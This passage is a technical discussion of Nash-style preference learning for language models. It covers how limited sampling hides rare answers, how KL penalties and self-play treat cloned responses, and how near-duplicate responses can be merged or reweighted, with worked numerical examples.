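The theorem by Maura-Rivero and colleagues about Nash learning covers all possible responses up to a length limit, but annotators see only a small subset of them. Procaccia and colleagues include this gap in their model, which has an infinite set of possible alternatives and a finite subset that the developer observes. A learned preference model can compare texts that no annotator has seen, but a good answer can't be chosen if no model generates it.

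The middle set has no sharp boundary. A language model gives almost every text some probability, but a probability of one in a billion is practically zero. Some sampling settings rule texts out completely. For example, top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words) that together have 90% of the probability, so a text that needs a less likely token can't appear.

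### How many samples does a rare answer need?

Suppose a model asked to describe Paris writes about romance 70% of the time, food 20%, art 8% and history 2%, in many different wordings. A theme with probability p appears at least once in n independent samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For four samples, this probability is 0.992 for romance, 0.590 for food, 0.284 for art and 0.078 for history. These sum to 1.94, the average number of distinct themes in four samples.

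| Samples | Average number of distinct answers | Chance that history appears | Pairs of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.94 | 7.8% | 6 |
| 16 | 2.98 | 27.6% | 120 |
| 64 | 3.72 | 72.6% | 2,016 |
| 149 | 3.95 | 95.1% | 11,026 |

A 95% chance of seeing the history answer takes 149 samples.

Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer the history answer to each of the other three. It is then the Condorcet winner, so a maximal lottery over all four answers gives it probability 1. But 92% of sets of four samples don't include it, so it can't be chosen from them. If a set contains the other three answers, the lottery is again 0.425 for food, 0.151 for art and 0.425 for romance. Whichever of these it returns, 60% of annotators would prefer the history answer. The lottery is still maximal for the answers in the set, and nobody could tell from the margins between those answers that a better one is missing.

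Averaged over all possible sets of four, the lottery returns romance 71% of the time, art 15%, history 8% and food 6%. Romance does so well because 65% of sets include it but neither art nor history, the two answers that beat it. So even under a cloning-consistent rule, the result depends on how often the model writes each answer, because that affects which rivals are in the set.

A single figure for the variety of a model's output is the effective number of answers, the inverse of the summed squares of the answers' probabilities:

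1 / (0.70² + 0.20² + 0.08² + 0.02²) = 1 / 0.537 = 1.86

Four equally likely answers would give 4. The 0.537 is the chance that two samples contain the same answer, so in more than half of random pairs, annotators would be comparing two versions of one answer. *Reflective Preference Optimization (RPO)* (2025) describes the same problem in training, where two responses from one model are often so alike that comparing them provides little information.

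However, the effective number is a poor guide to rare answers. If the model never wrote about history, the Condorcet winner, and instead wrote about romance 72% of the time, the number would fall only from 1.86 to 1.77.

### How alike are model responses?

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 70 language models, collecting 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts. It measured similarity with text embeddings, which score responses to unrelated prompts at about 0.1 to 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's responses to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were nearly as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82.

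Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible responses to the same prompt will look alike by this standard. They found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even between responses that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of such pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study's data, pairs of responses to the same prompt exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

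Counting ideas is more useful for measuring coverage than scoring similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 models and had a language model label what each response compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses. Among the 617 responses that offered a single metaphor, 85.1% used a river, and the effective number of ideas was 1.86.

This equals the Paris figure only by coincidence. Schaeffer and colleagues define the effective number differently, as the exponential of the Shannon entropy, which gives rare answers more weight and would be 2.34 for the Paris answers. By the summed-squares definition, their metaphors have an effective number below 1.4.

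Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested. Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might repeat themselves just as much.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can be more varied than the data they should match, depending on the model and the dataset. But *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026), a study of 23 models, generally found repetition across 13 languages, so the problem isn't confined to English.

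### Do people want the missing answers?

Repetition does little harm unless people want the answers that models leave out. To test whether they do, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with public speaking. Each participant saw 20 prompts and chose the best of four responses to each. One was the default response of Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers picked the other three to express opposite values and a balance between them.

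Most of the prompts were about two contrasts from the World Values Survey. One sets traditional values, such as religion and family, against secular-rational ones. The other sets survival values, meaning economic and physical security, against self-expression. Participants within every country differed widely on both.

The researchers then had 21 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, respond to the same prompts. A GPT-4o judge, which agreed with the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time, classified the values in each response. In English, almost all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of participants had preferences in the range that the models covered. In Hindi, some models shifted towards traditional and survival values, so the language of a prompt can change which answers are available.

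The 41% excludes the times a participant chose the default response. Participants chose it 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. A response that more than half of annotators rank first is the Condorcet winner, and a maximal lottery gives it all the probability. These percentages are averages over prompts, but they suggest that for many prompts, at least in the United States, the default would have won even with the alternatives on the list. The survey therefore shows that many people prefer answers that models seldom write, but not that those answers would win a majority.

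### Ways to widen the set

The simplest way to get more varied candidates is to raise the temperature, which spreads the model's probability more evenly over possible next tokens. If temperature acted on whole answers, doubling it from 1 to 2 would make each answer's probability proportional to its square root, and the history answer would rise from 2% to 8%. But temperature acts on one token at a time, so much of the extra randomness may affect only the wording. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values in the responses. Jiang and colleagues tried a temperature of 2 with min-p sampling, which drops tokens that are much less likely than the top one, and 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

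Sampling from several models helps only if they favour different answers. If 21 models each write the history answer 2% of the time, four samples from the whole group are no more likely to include it than four from one model. If one of the 21 instead writes it 40% of the time, the group average is 3.8%, and the chance of seeing it in four samples rises only from 7.8% to 14.4%. To benefit more from the unusual model, a developer would have to know which one it was and sample from it on purpose.

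Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response in a set makes similar ones less likely. They use a single instruction to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values". With ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1, a set of four responses included a traditional one 15% of the time and a survival-oriented one 30% of the time, averaged over models. With the instruction, these figures rose to 60% and 53%.

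They also tested whether the wider sets made preferences easier to learn. A GPT-4o judge simulated an annotator who always favours one kind of value, and chose the best response in each set. The researchers then trained Llama models on these choices and measured how often the judge preferred a trained model's responses to the original model's. The win rates below are for Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.

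| Value the judge favoured | One model, separate samples | 21 models, separate samples | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Traditional | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Self-expression | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Survival | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

One model with the right instruction did better than 21 models without it, and the same was true in 31 of the 32 combinations of value, training method and model size. Because the same judge chose the training responses and scored the results, its errors matter less here than they otherwise would. The test still favours the instruction, because the instruction asks for different values and the judge looks for values. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the same benefit for other kinds of preference. The four Paris answers differ in topic, so a request for diverse values might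 not produce the one about history.

Asking for several answers at once probably helps because models have often learned answers that they rarely give. According to *Sample What You Say* (2026), earlier work found that models asked for a random draw tend to return the same answer each time, even when they can describe the correct distribution. The time metaphors fit this pattern, since 26 of the 37 things that the responses compared time to appeared only in responses that listed several metaphors. Verbalized sampling also asks a model for several responses at once, along with their probabilities.

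Rewording the prompt without asking for a list has a less certain effect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, including one that told the model to avoid the metaphor most language models would produce. Under the strongest two, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, but this increase was not statistically significant.

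Zhang and colleagues used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. The first set of responses in each conversation contains three that the model generated together and one default response, so annotators can still choose what the model would normally write.

### What happens over repeated rounds

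Nash learning is usually on-policy, meaning the model being trained writes the responses for each round and its updated version writes those for the next. This process can save a rare answer or eliminate it, depending on how many responses the developer samples.

Suppose the developer draws a very large number of sets of four Paris responses, computes the maximal lottery for each set, and trains the model to match the average. The history answer wins every set that contains it, so its probability rises from 2% to 7.8% after one round, then to 27.6%, 72.6% and 99.4% in the next three rounds. If the developer instead draws only one set of four, there is a 92% chance that it contains no history answer. A model trained to match the lottery on that set would never write about history again, even after more rounds. There is a 65% chance that romance would be the only answer left after one round.

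Real training is more gradual, because each round changes the model only partly and a penalty usually holds it near the reference policy. But two theoretical results show the same contrast. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that on-policy DPO approaches its target exponentially fast if each batch exceeds a threshold size. Each round moves the model closer to the target, which makes the next batch more informative. The threshold depends on how well the model covers the target's responses, and it can be very large if the starting model rarely writes them. The proof also assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, which rules out cycles.

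Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove a negative result for Nash learning itself. They construct a case in which a standard on-policy algorithm, INPO, remains a fixed distance from the equilibrium throughout T rounds of n samples, with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ e^(1/(4τ)),

where τ is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. With τ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the algorithm can take about 900 million samples and still have a 95% chance of failing. With τ = 0.1, the bound rules nothing out. A weak penalty makes the problem harder because the equilibrium may then rely on responses that the reference policy almost never writes.

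This worst case does not predict what happens with ordinary prompts. To address it, Nan and colleagues add a second policy that looks for opponents the training has covered poorly, and they sample responses from it too. A practical version of the method, which they used to train Llama 3 8B, outperformed the other methods they tested on several benchmarks.

Measurements of actual training show that the narrowing is neither steady nor inevitable. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed related models through successive training stages. One line of models lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, and another lost most of it during DPO. Later reinforcement learning restored some variety to the first line on most tasks. On a set of school maths problems, reinforcement learning removed 37% of the base model's variety as the model settled on the dominant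 correct method. That loss may be harmless, since each problem has one right answer.

### What a wider set costs

Most answers that the model rarely writes are rare because they are poor. If the margins are exact, adding an answer that loses to the existing lottery doesn't change the lottery, just as adding a weaker copy doesn't. But if the margins are estimated, a poor answer can appear to beat a better one by chance. Suppose the true Condorcet winner beats each of 20 poor answers with probability 0.6, and annotators compare it with each of them ten times. Each poor answer has a 17% chance of winning six or more of its ten comparisons. There is a 97% chance that at least one of the 20 does so, in which case the true winner no longer gets probability 1.

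More comparisons reduce this risk, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of responses. Distinguishing a margin of 0.2 from zero at the 95% level takes about 96 comparisons per pair, so covering every pair takes 576 comparisons with four responses, 11,520 with 16 and more than a million with 149. Negatively correlated sampling is attractive partly because it can add distinct answers without adding hundreds of copies of the common ones.

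A learned preference model avoids most of this labelling, but it may be least reliable on the comparisons that a wider set of candidates adds. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human judgments on each of 500 pairs of responses to open-ended prompts. The scores of reward models and LLM judges matched human judgments less well when people considered the two responses similar in quality or disagreed about which was better. Some of this drop is expected, because correlations usually fall when the items differ less. But distinct answers that appeal to different people often form such pairs, and small errors in their margins can change which of them the lottery returns.

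## Does Nash training keep the protection against clones?

Nash training keeps part of the protection against clones. If people don't care which wording of an answer they get, spreading the answer over more wordings does not by itself change how often the trained model gives it. But the trained model does give an answer more often if the reference policy gave it more probability.

The exact lottery can be computed from a known margin matrix alone. A trained model instead learns by playing against its own samples, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and its margins come from a preference model fitted to data.

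### The equilibrium with a penalty

Munos and colleagues include the penalty because a preference model may be most accurate on responses the reference policy tends to write, or because developers know that policy is safe. *Game-Theoretic Regularized Self-Play Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) connects the penalty with over-optimisation, in which a model exploits flaws in whatever it is trained to satisfy.

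In the penalised game, each player's payoff is its probability of winning, minus τ times the KL divergence of its policy π from the reference policy π_ref, plus τ times its opponent's KL divergence from π_ref. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. Munos and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, π*.

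Let w(y) be the probability that y beats a response drawn from π*. At the equilibrium, no shift of probability between responses can help, so w(y) − τ ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) has the same value for every y. Therefore π*(y) is proportional to

π_ref(y) × e^(w(y)/τ).

*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (Vojnović, 2026) gives the same formula, and *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines the same game with λ in place of τ. The exponent contains a win rate. If it contained an expected margin instead, τ would become 2τ, because a margin changes twice as fast as a win rate. IPO's solution also has this form, but its win rates are against a fixed policy rather than the equilibrium itself.

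Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer B to answer A, but the reference policy gives A 90%. B wins 0.6 of the time against A and 0.5 against itself, while A wins 0.5 and 0.4. B's win rate is thus 0.1 higher whatever the mixture, and the odds of B to A are (1/9) × e^(0.1/τ). The table shows B's probability after training, for this reference policy and three others:

| Reference probability of B | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.046 | τ = 0.01 |
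|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.996 |
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.49 | above 0.999 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.69 | above 0.999 |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.90 | above 0.999 |

The maximal lottery gives B probability 1 in every case. With the penalty, B overtakes A only when τ is below M(B,A) / (2 ln(reference odds of A to B)), which is 0.0455 for odds of 9 to 1. This threshold depends on the logarithm of the odds, so raising them to a million to one only lowers it to about 0.007. The threshold is also proportional to M(B,A), so with a narrower majority of 51 to 49 and odds of 9 to 1, τ must be below 0.0046.

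The equilibrium is still close to maximal when τ is small. No answer can beat it by an expected margin of more than 2τ ln(1/r), where r is the answer's reference probability. When r is 10%, that limit is 0.046 at τ = 0.01 but 0.46 at τ = 0.1.

### Dividing an answer and raising its total

Now let B be a cluster of exact clones, with annotators evenly split between any two of them. Every wording has the same win rate against outsiders and wins half the time against the other wordings, so they all have the same w. Adding their probabilities gives a total proportional to

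(sum of their reference probabilities) × e^(w/τ).

This is the formula for a single response whose reference probability is the cluster's total. The win rates of responses outside the cluster also depend only on the cluster's total probability. Since the equilibrium is unique, every answer gets the same total probability as it would if the cluster were a single response, and each wording's share of the cluster equals its share under the reference policy.

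If the reference policy divides B's 10% equally among twenty wordings, B still gets 0.23 at τ = 0.1, or a little over 0.01 for each wording. If a new wording instead raises B's total to 20%, B gets 0.40. A developer might cause such an increase without noticing, for example by fine-tuning the reference policy on data in which one answer appears many times.

The penalty also settles exact ties between answers, where the maximal lottery is not unique. If A and B are the only answers and they tie, both keep their reference probabilities.

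This result changes when people prefer some of the wordings to others. A wording that most people prefer gains probability relative to the others, and this shift away from the reference split is penalized. By the same equations, the cluster behaves like a single text whose reference probability is the cluster's total multiplied by e^(−D), where D is the KL divergence of the new split from the reference split. If one wording ends up with nearly all of the cluster's probability, the cluster behaves like a single text with little more than that wording's own reference probability.

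At τ = 0.03, for instance, B gets probability 0.76 when nobody cares which of the twenty wordings they see. If 60% of annotators prefer one of the wordings to each of the others, B gets 0.68, although no one's opinion of A has changed. These preferences would not affect how the exact lottery divides probability between A and B.

The penalty also lets near-duplicates share their cluster's probability when one narrowly beats the other. In the Paris example without the penalty, a 52% majority for c′ over c gives c′ all of the romance cluster's 0.425. With τ = 0.1, the same cluster total, and equal reference probabilities for both texts, c′ would get about 52% of that total and c about 48%.

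*Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences* proves that regularisation improves the axiomatic properties of the von Neumann winner, another name for a maximal lottery, while Borda's rule still fails key axioms when regularised. But Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) don't list cloning-consistency among the properties of the KL-regularised rule in *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning*. The original axiom doesn't involve a reference policy, so extending it would require deciding how much reference probability to give a new clone.

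### Why the penalty calms approximate clones

In return for this dependence on the reference policy, the result varies smoothly with the margins. In the example where 200 annotators split 101 to 99 on every pair, adding a second art text, b′, lowers the probability of the food answer a from 1 to 0 in the maximal lottery. Suppose the reference policy gives food and art one half each, and b′ takes half of art's share. The probability of a is then:

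| Penalty | Before b′ | After b′ |
|---|---|---|
| None (maximal lottery) | 1 | 0 |
| τ = 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| τ = 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| τ = 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Ma and colleagues prove a general version for smooth penalties, in which the equilibrium moves at most in proportion to the change in the payoffs and moves less when the penalty is stronger. The KL penalty is not smooth where a probability reaches zero, but the argument still holds because the equilibrium gives positive probability to every answer the reference policy can produce. If no margin changes by more than e, no answer's probability changes by more than e/(4τ).

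We can apply this to an approximate clone by comparing it with an exact clone that has the same reference probability and ties with the original. Here the margins differ by at most 0.02, so at τ = 0.1 the food answer can lose at most 0.05, and it actually loses 0.013.

A single tolerance therefore works for every prompt, which is impossible for the maximal lottery. At τ = 0.1, keeping every difference in the margins to at most 0.02 is enough to keep the change below 0.05, however close the leading answers are. This is possible because the regularised rule no longer gives a Condorcet winner probability 1. The guarantee is of little use when the penalty is weak. At τ = 0.001, a difference of 0.02 in the margins gives a limit of 5, but no probability can change by more than 1 anyway.

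### What self-play does to clones

Training takes many small steps to reach an equilibrium, and may never reach one. In each round, the simplest form of self-play without a penalty multiplies the probability of each response y by e^(η w(y)), where w(y) is the response's win rate against the current policy and η is the learning rate. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to one.

Each round of training multiplies the probabilities of clones with equal win rates by the same number, so the ratio between them never changes. If the model starts out writing one romance text three times as often as its clone, it still does so after a thousand rounds. The starting policy therefore determines how the clones divide the cluster's probability, which cloning-consistency leaves open. The cluster's total probability is multiplied by the same number, so it changes as if the cluster were one response.

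Even without a penalty, the starting policy affects the result if training stops early. In the 60 to 40 example, each round multiplies the odds of B to A by e^(0.1η). With η = 1, B's probability rises from 10% to 23% after 10 rounds, 50% after 22 and nearly 100% after 100. For two answers, stopping after n rounds gives the same result as a penalty of τ = 1/(ηn).

When preferences form a cycle, self-play also shows why copies distort a Borda score but not the final lottery. Suppose training starts with equal probability on the 22 Paris texts, twenty of which are about romance. In the first round, the win rates are the Borda scores for that mixture, so art grows fastest because it beats the twenty romance texts. A fixed Borda score would keep rewarding art for those wins, but in self-play the opponents change with the policy, and once art is common, food gains because it beats art.

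The policy may circle the equilibrium instead of settling there. Munos and colleagues note that, for many such algorithms, only the average of the policies over all rounds is guaranteed to converge. Vojnović bounds how far this average can be from a maximal lottery in a network of models that learn from one another, of which a single model is the simplest case. The odds between tied clones are the same in every round, so they are also the same in the average.

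Optimistic multiplicative updates, which use recent payoffs to anticipate the next round, can make the policy itself converge. *Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (2020) proves that this convergence is exponentially fast when the equilibrium is unique. Exact clones violate that condition because every way of splitting probability between tied clones is an equilibrium. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) removes the uniqueness condition. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) reports that the updates also converge exponentially fast without a unique equilibrium if an entropy penalty is added.

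Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues propose, mixes the current policy with the reference policy before each update. This gradually moves the odds between clones from their starting value to the reference policy's odds. If the odds start at 9 to 1, the reference odds are even, and ητ is 0.1, each round removes a tenth of the remaining difference in log odds. After ten rounds, the odds are about 2 to 1. If training starts from the reference policy, as it usually does, the odds between clones don't change.

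Developers can also replace the reference policy with the current policy from time to time. The penalty then slows each move without tying the model permanently to its starting point. In the 60 to 40 example with τ = 0.1, repeatedly solving the game and resetting the reference gives B a probability of 0.23, then 0.45, 0.69, 0.86 and 0.94. The dependence on the original reference fades, but tied wordings keep their original odds relative to each other.

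Neural networks do not follow these formulas exactly. Language models learn by policy gradients, which use samples to estimate how to adjust the model's parameters. If each text had its own score, with probabilities proportional to e^score, an ordinary gradient step would change that score in proportion to the text's current probability. The score of a wording with a probability of 0.5% would change one-twentieth as fast as that of a single text with 10%, so an answer divided among twenty wordings would gain probability more slowly at first. The most common wording of a successful answer would also gain probability faster than the other wordings.

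In a real model, the wordings share parameters, so a step that makes one more likely will often make similar ones more likely too. This should offset some of the delay, but the equations don't determine how much.

The choice of opponent also matters. In the neural version of Nash-MD, the opponent is a mixture of the current policy and the reference policy. The mixture can range from the current policy alone, which is self-play, to the reference policy alone. When the opponent is the reference policy alone, the target is again a Borda score that depends on how often that policy writes each answer. Munos and colleagues trained summarisation models with several mixtures, and those with a weight of 0.125 to 0.375 on the reference policy did better than either extreme, as judged by PaLM 2 Large. The experiment did not vary the number of duplicates, so it doesn't show how the mixture changes their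 effect.

### The "Jackpot!" experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the unpenalised objective still yields a maximal lottery when annotators must choose between responses they like equally, provided they choose at random. This matters for duplicates because an annotator who sees two wordings of one answer will often be indifferent, and random choices between them average out to a margin of zero.

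They also trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. One copy learned by standard RLHF with a reward model, and another by self-play preference optimisation (SPO), which samples several responses, scores each by its average win rate against the others, and reinforces those that score well. Each simulated dataset had 2,048 comparisons.

| Simulated population | Standard RLHF | Self-play |
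|---|---|---|
| Red and blue only; three of five prefer blue | Blue | Blue |
| The same five people, with green added | Red | Blue |
| Ana, Bob and Carla's cycle | Green | About a third each |

Where the table names one colour, the model returned it almost every time. In the cycle, RLHF's choice of green was arbitrary.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues present the first two rows as a test of whether an irrelevant option changes the result. The rows also test the effect of a clone, because all five people rank green directly below red, which makes green an exact clone of red by Tideman's definition. Adding green changed RLHF's result from blue to red, while self-play's result stayed blue.

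This result is encouraging, but the setup removed most of what makes a trained model differ from the exact rule. The researchers set the initial KL penalty to zero and replaced the learned preference model with a table of the actual vote shares in the dataset. They drew one tenth of each batch uniformly from the three colours, so no colour could disappear from training. They also raised an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output.

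The entropy bonus favours no colour when each colour has one word, but it might favour colours that can be worded in more ways, because rewarding Shannon entropy over texts has the same effect as penalising departures from a uniform distribution over them. If 20 of 22 texts were about romance, the bonus would pull the model towards writing about romance 91% of the time.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have added reworded duplicates to Nash-style training and measured the result. The closest recent work is the theorem on weaker clones in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, which is about evaluating finished models. A direct test could vary the number of wordings and their total reference probability separately. For clones that people like equally, the equilibrium formula predicts that only the total reference probability will matter.

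### Duplicates in the preference data

Duplicates can also do harm before the game is played, by changing the margins that the preference model predicts. With unlimited data and no restriction on its form, a preference model learns the true win rate of every pair it sees, however often each pair occurs. Munos and colleagues count this as an advantage over reward models, which depend on the mix of responses even under those conditions. They add that with limited data or an approximate model, the learned preferences may still depend on which pairs were compared most often.

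Limited data is the simpler problem. Suppose a developer can collect only 2,310 comparisons and spreads them evenly over all pairs. With one text for each of the three Paris answers, food is compared with art 770 times, and the standard error of their margin is at most 0.036. With twenty romance texts, there are 231 pairs, and 1,900 of the comparisons are between two romance texts. Only ten compare food with art, so the standard error of their margin can be as high as 0.32, which is larger than the true margin of 0.28.

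Procaccia and colleagues point out that datasets can become unbalanced in this way through accidental repetition or through deliberate manipulation.

More data doesn't remove the bias that comes from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues say that when one set of parameters must fit all comparisons, the most common or influential kinds of comparison can dominate the fit, and the model may get other pairs wrong. Their theorem is about reward models, but pairwise preference models share parameters too. Lee, Hong and colleagues study one such model in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*. It represents each response by a list of features and uses a single matrix to compare any two lists. The model can represent cycles, but the same matrix has to fit every pair.

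A crude model shows what can go wrong. Suppose its only input is which of two texts is longer, and it learns one number, the probability that the longer text wins. The food text is the longest, the art text is the shortest, and the romance texts are in between. Annotators choose the longer text 60% of the time when they compare two romance texts, which differ in little besides length, and 40% of the time in every other pair.

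The romance texts are exact margin clones, since each beats food by 60 to 40 and loses to art by 60 to 40. Art beats everything and is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery on the true margins always returns it. But the model's best estimate is the overall share of comparisons that the longer text wins, which depends on how many pairs come from within the cluster:

| Romance texts | Pairs within the cluster | Estimated chance that the longer text wins | Answer returned |
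|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 3 | 40.0% | Art |
| 5 | 10 of 21 | 49.5% | Art |
| 6 | 15 of 28 | 50.7% | Food |
| 20 | 190 of 231 | 56.5% | Food |

Adding the sixth romance text moves all the probability from art to food. The voting rule is working correctly, but the model learned from comparisons between duplicates to favor longer texts, and it applied this to answers where annotators prefer the shorter text. A real preference model has far more features and could learn that the effect of length varies between comparisons. Experiments would be needed to show how much of this bias remains in practice.

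Ma and colleagues address a related problem, in which developers observe only some comparisons for each prompt. Their method estimates how likely each comparison was to enter the data and uses this to correct the predicted margins. It requires every relevant comparison to have some chance of being observed, so it can't recover preferences about an answer that annotators never see. They tested it on choosing between AI systems, where a few candidates recur across many prompts, not on choosing between wordings of one answer.

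## Can duplicates be merged or given less weight?

Developers can merge duplicates or give them less weight, and either step can remove much of the distortion that copies cause in Bradley–Terry rewards. But there is no natural boundary between near-duplicates and distinct responses, so someone has to decide which differences count. A maximal lottery needs neither step for exact clones, and merging responses that are not clones can make its result worse.

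### Removing exact copies

A program can easily find identical texts, treat them as one response and pool their comparisons. Procaccia and colleagues note that exact copies then have no effect on a standard Bradley–Terry fit, provided the data contain the true win rate for every pair.

The merged text must also count only once. If twenty identical romance texts are merged into one that still counts as 20 of every 22 opponents, the Borda scores stay the same and art still ranks first. Giving the three answers equal weight puts food back in first place.

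Language models seldom repeat a long response word for word, however, and a single changed comma is enough to defeat an exact match.

### Weighting by nearest neighbour

To handle near-duplicates, Procaccia and colleagues keep every response but give less weight to those in crowded regions. Their method has four steps:

1. An embedding model turns each response into a point, ideally placing similar texts close together.
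2. The developer chooses a reference space, a region of points that stands for all possible responses.
3. Each response y gets a weight w(y), the share of the reference space that is closer to y than to any other response in the data. Responses that are equally close to a point share it.
4. The developer fits rewards by minimising a weighted loss:

L_w(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z w(y) w(z) P(y,z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ_y w(y) r(y)²

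This is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with w in place of the comparison distribution D, plus a penalty of strength λ that keeps the rewards finite. At the minimum, every response satisfies

Σ_z w(z) P(y,z) = λ r(y) + Σ_z w(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)).

The left-hand side is the response's weighted win rate. As in the unweighted fit, responses with higher win rates get higher rewards. The weighted win rate is still a Borda score, but the mix of opponents now depends on where the responses lie in the reference space.

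In an example from the same paper, the reference space is the unit square, with responses at three of its corners. The responses at (0,0) and (1,1) have weight 0.375 each, and the one at (1,0) has 0.25. Adding a near-copy of (1,1) at (0.9,1) leaves the original with 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395. The other two weights change little, from 0.375 to 0.340 at (0,0) and from 0.25 to 0.240 at (1,0).

Suppose (0,0) is the food answer, (1,0) is art and (1,1) is romance, with the same win rates as before. Food ranks first as long as romance has less than 42.5% of the weight. If every text counts equally, a single copy of the romance answer pushes romance past that limit. With nearest-neighbour weights, the two romance texts together have 42.0% of the weight, so food stays just ahead. A looser paraphrase at (0.8,1) would raise their share to 45.6% and put art first. The number of copies matters much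 less than their spread. Eighteen more texts between (0.9,1) and (1,1) would add almost nothing to romance's share.

### Why close copies have little effect

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted fit is robust to approximate clones, meaning that adding a close enough copy changes the rewards as little as we like. They assume that the data contain the true win rates and that no annotator's reward changes by more than K per unit of distance.

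Under that assumption, a copy at distance ε has win rates within Kε/4 of the original's, so their weighted win rates also differ by at most Kε/4. The right-hand side of the equation above rises by at least λ for each unit of reward, so the two rewards differ by at most Kε/(4λ).

For the other responses, the proof goes from the old fit to the new one in three steps. It first adjusts the weights, giving the original both its own share and the copy's. It then splits the original into two identical responses, and finally gives the copy its real win rates. The split changes no rewards, and the effects of the other two steps shrink to zero as the copy gets closer to the original.

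The assumption about K is hard to satisfy when a tiny edit changes what people think of a response. A romance text with one wrong digit may be very close to the original, but annotators who notice the mistake will value the edited text much less. K must then be very large, so the guarantee covers only copies that are extremely close.

In the "Describe Paris" experiment, adding restaurant texts moved the highest average reward from romance to art under the standard fit, but the weighted fit gave roughly the same average rewards with or without them. The researchers estimated the weights by drawing 100,000 random points from the reference space and finding the text nearest to each. They first used the unit cube in the embedding space, then tried a smaller region in which each coordinate was within a factor of two of the same coordinate in some observed text. Romance again ranked first with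 and without the restaurant texts.

### The choice of space and distance

Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on the embedding, the distance and the reference space. In the unit-square example, if the developer extends the reference space to the right to make it two units wide, food's weight falls from 0.375 to 0.188, art's rises from 0.25 to 0.375, and romance's rises from 0.375 to 0.438. Romance's weight is now above 0.425, so art ranks first, although nobody has added a copy or changed their mind. No boundary is obviously correct, and Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that the unit cube may include many points that do not correspond to reasonable answers.

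Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, also object that near-copies can get very different weights, such as 0.025 and 0.395. The weights can also jump, with the original's weight going from 0.00025 when the copy is 0.001 away from (1,1) to 0.188 when the two coincide. The combined weight of the original and the copy hardly changes, so the theorem still holds. But when each text appears in only one comparison, the individual weights determine which comparisons influence the fit.

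They propose drawing a ball of the same radius around each response. Each point in the balls carries equal weight, which is split equally among the responses whose balls contain it. Near-copies then have similar weights, and the developer chooses a radius instead of a reference space. However, high-dimensional balls overlap little even when their centres are close. In 1,500 dimensions, the number that Procaccia and colleagues kept from their embeddings, two balls whose centres are a tenth of a radius apart share only about 5% of their volume, so a near-copy at that distance would count almost as a new answer.

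*Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) presents a later method that works with any distance measure. Its purpose is to stop influence campaigns from filling social media feeds with variations of one message. The method links every two texts whose distance is within a given threshold, and texts with exactly the same links form a class. One simple version gives each class equal weight and divides that weight equally among its members. The method then averages each text's weight over a range of thresholds.

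Here is how the different treatments weight the three Paris answers and the near-copy at (0.9,1):

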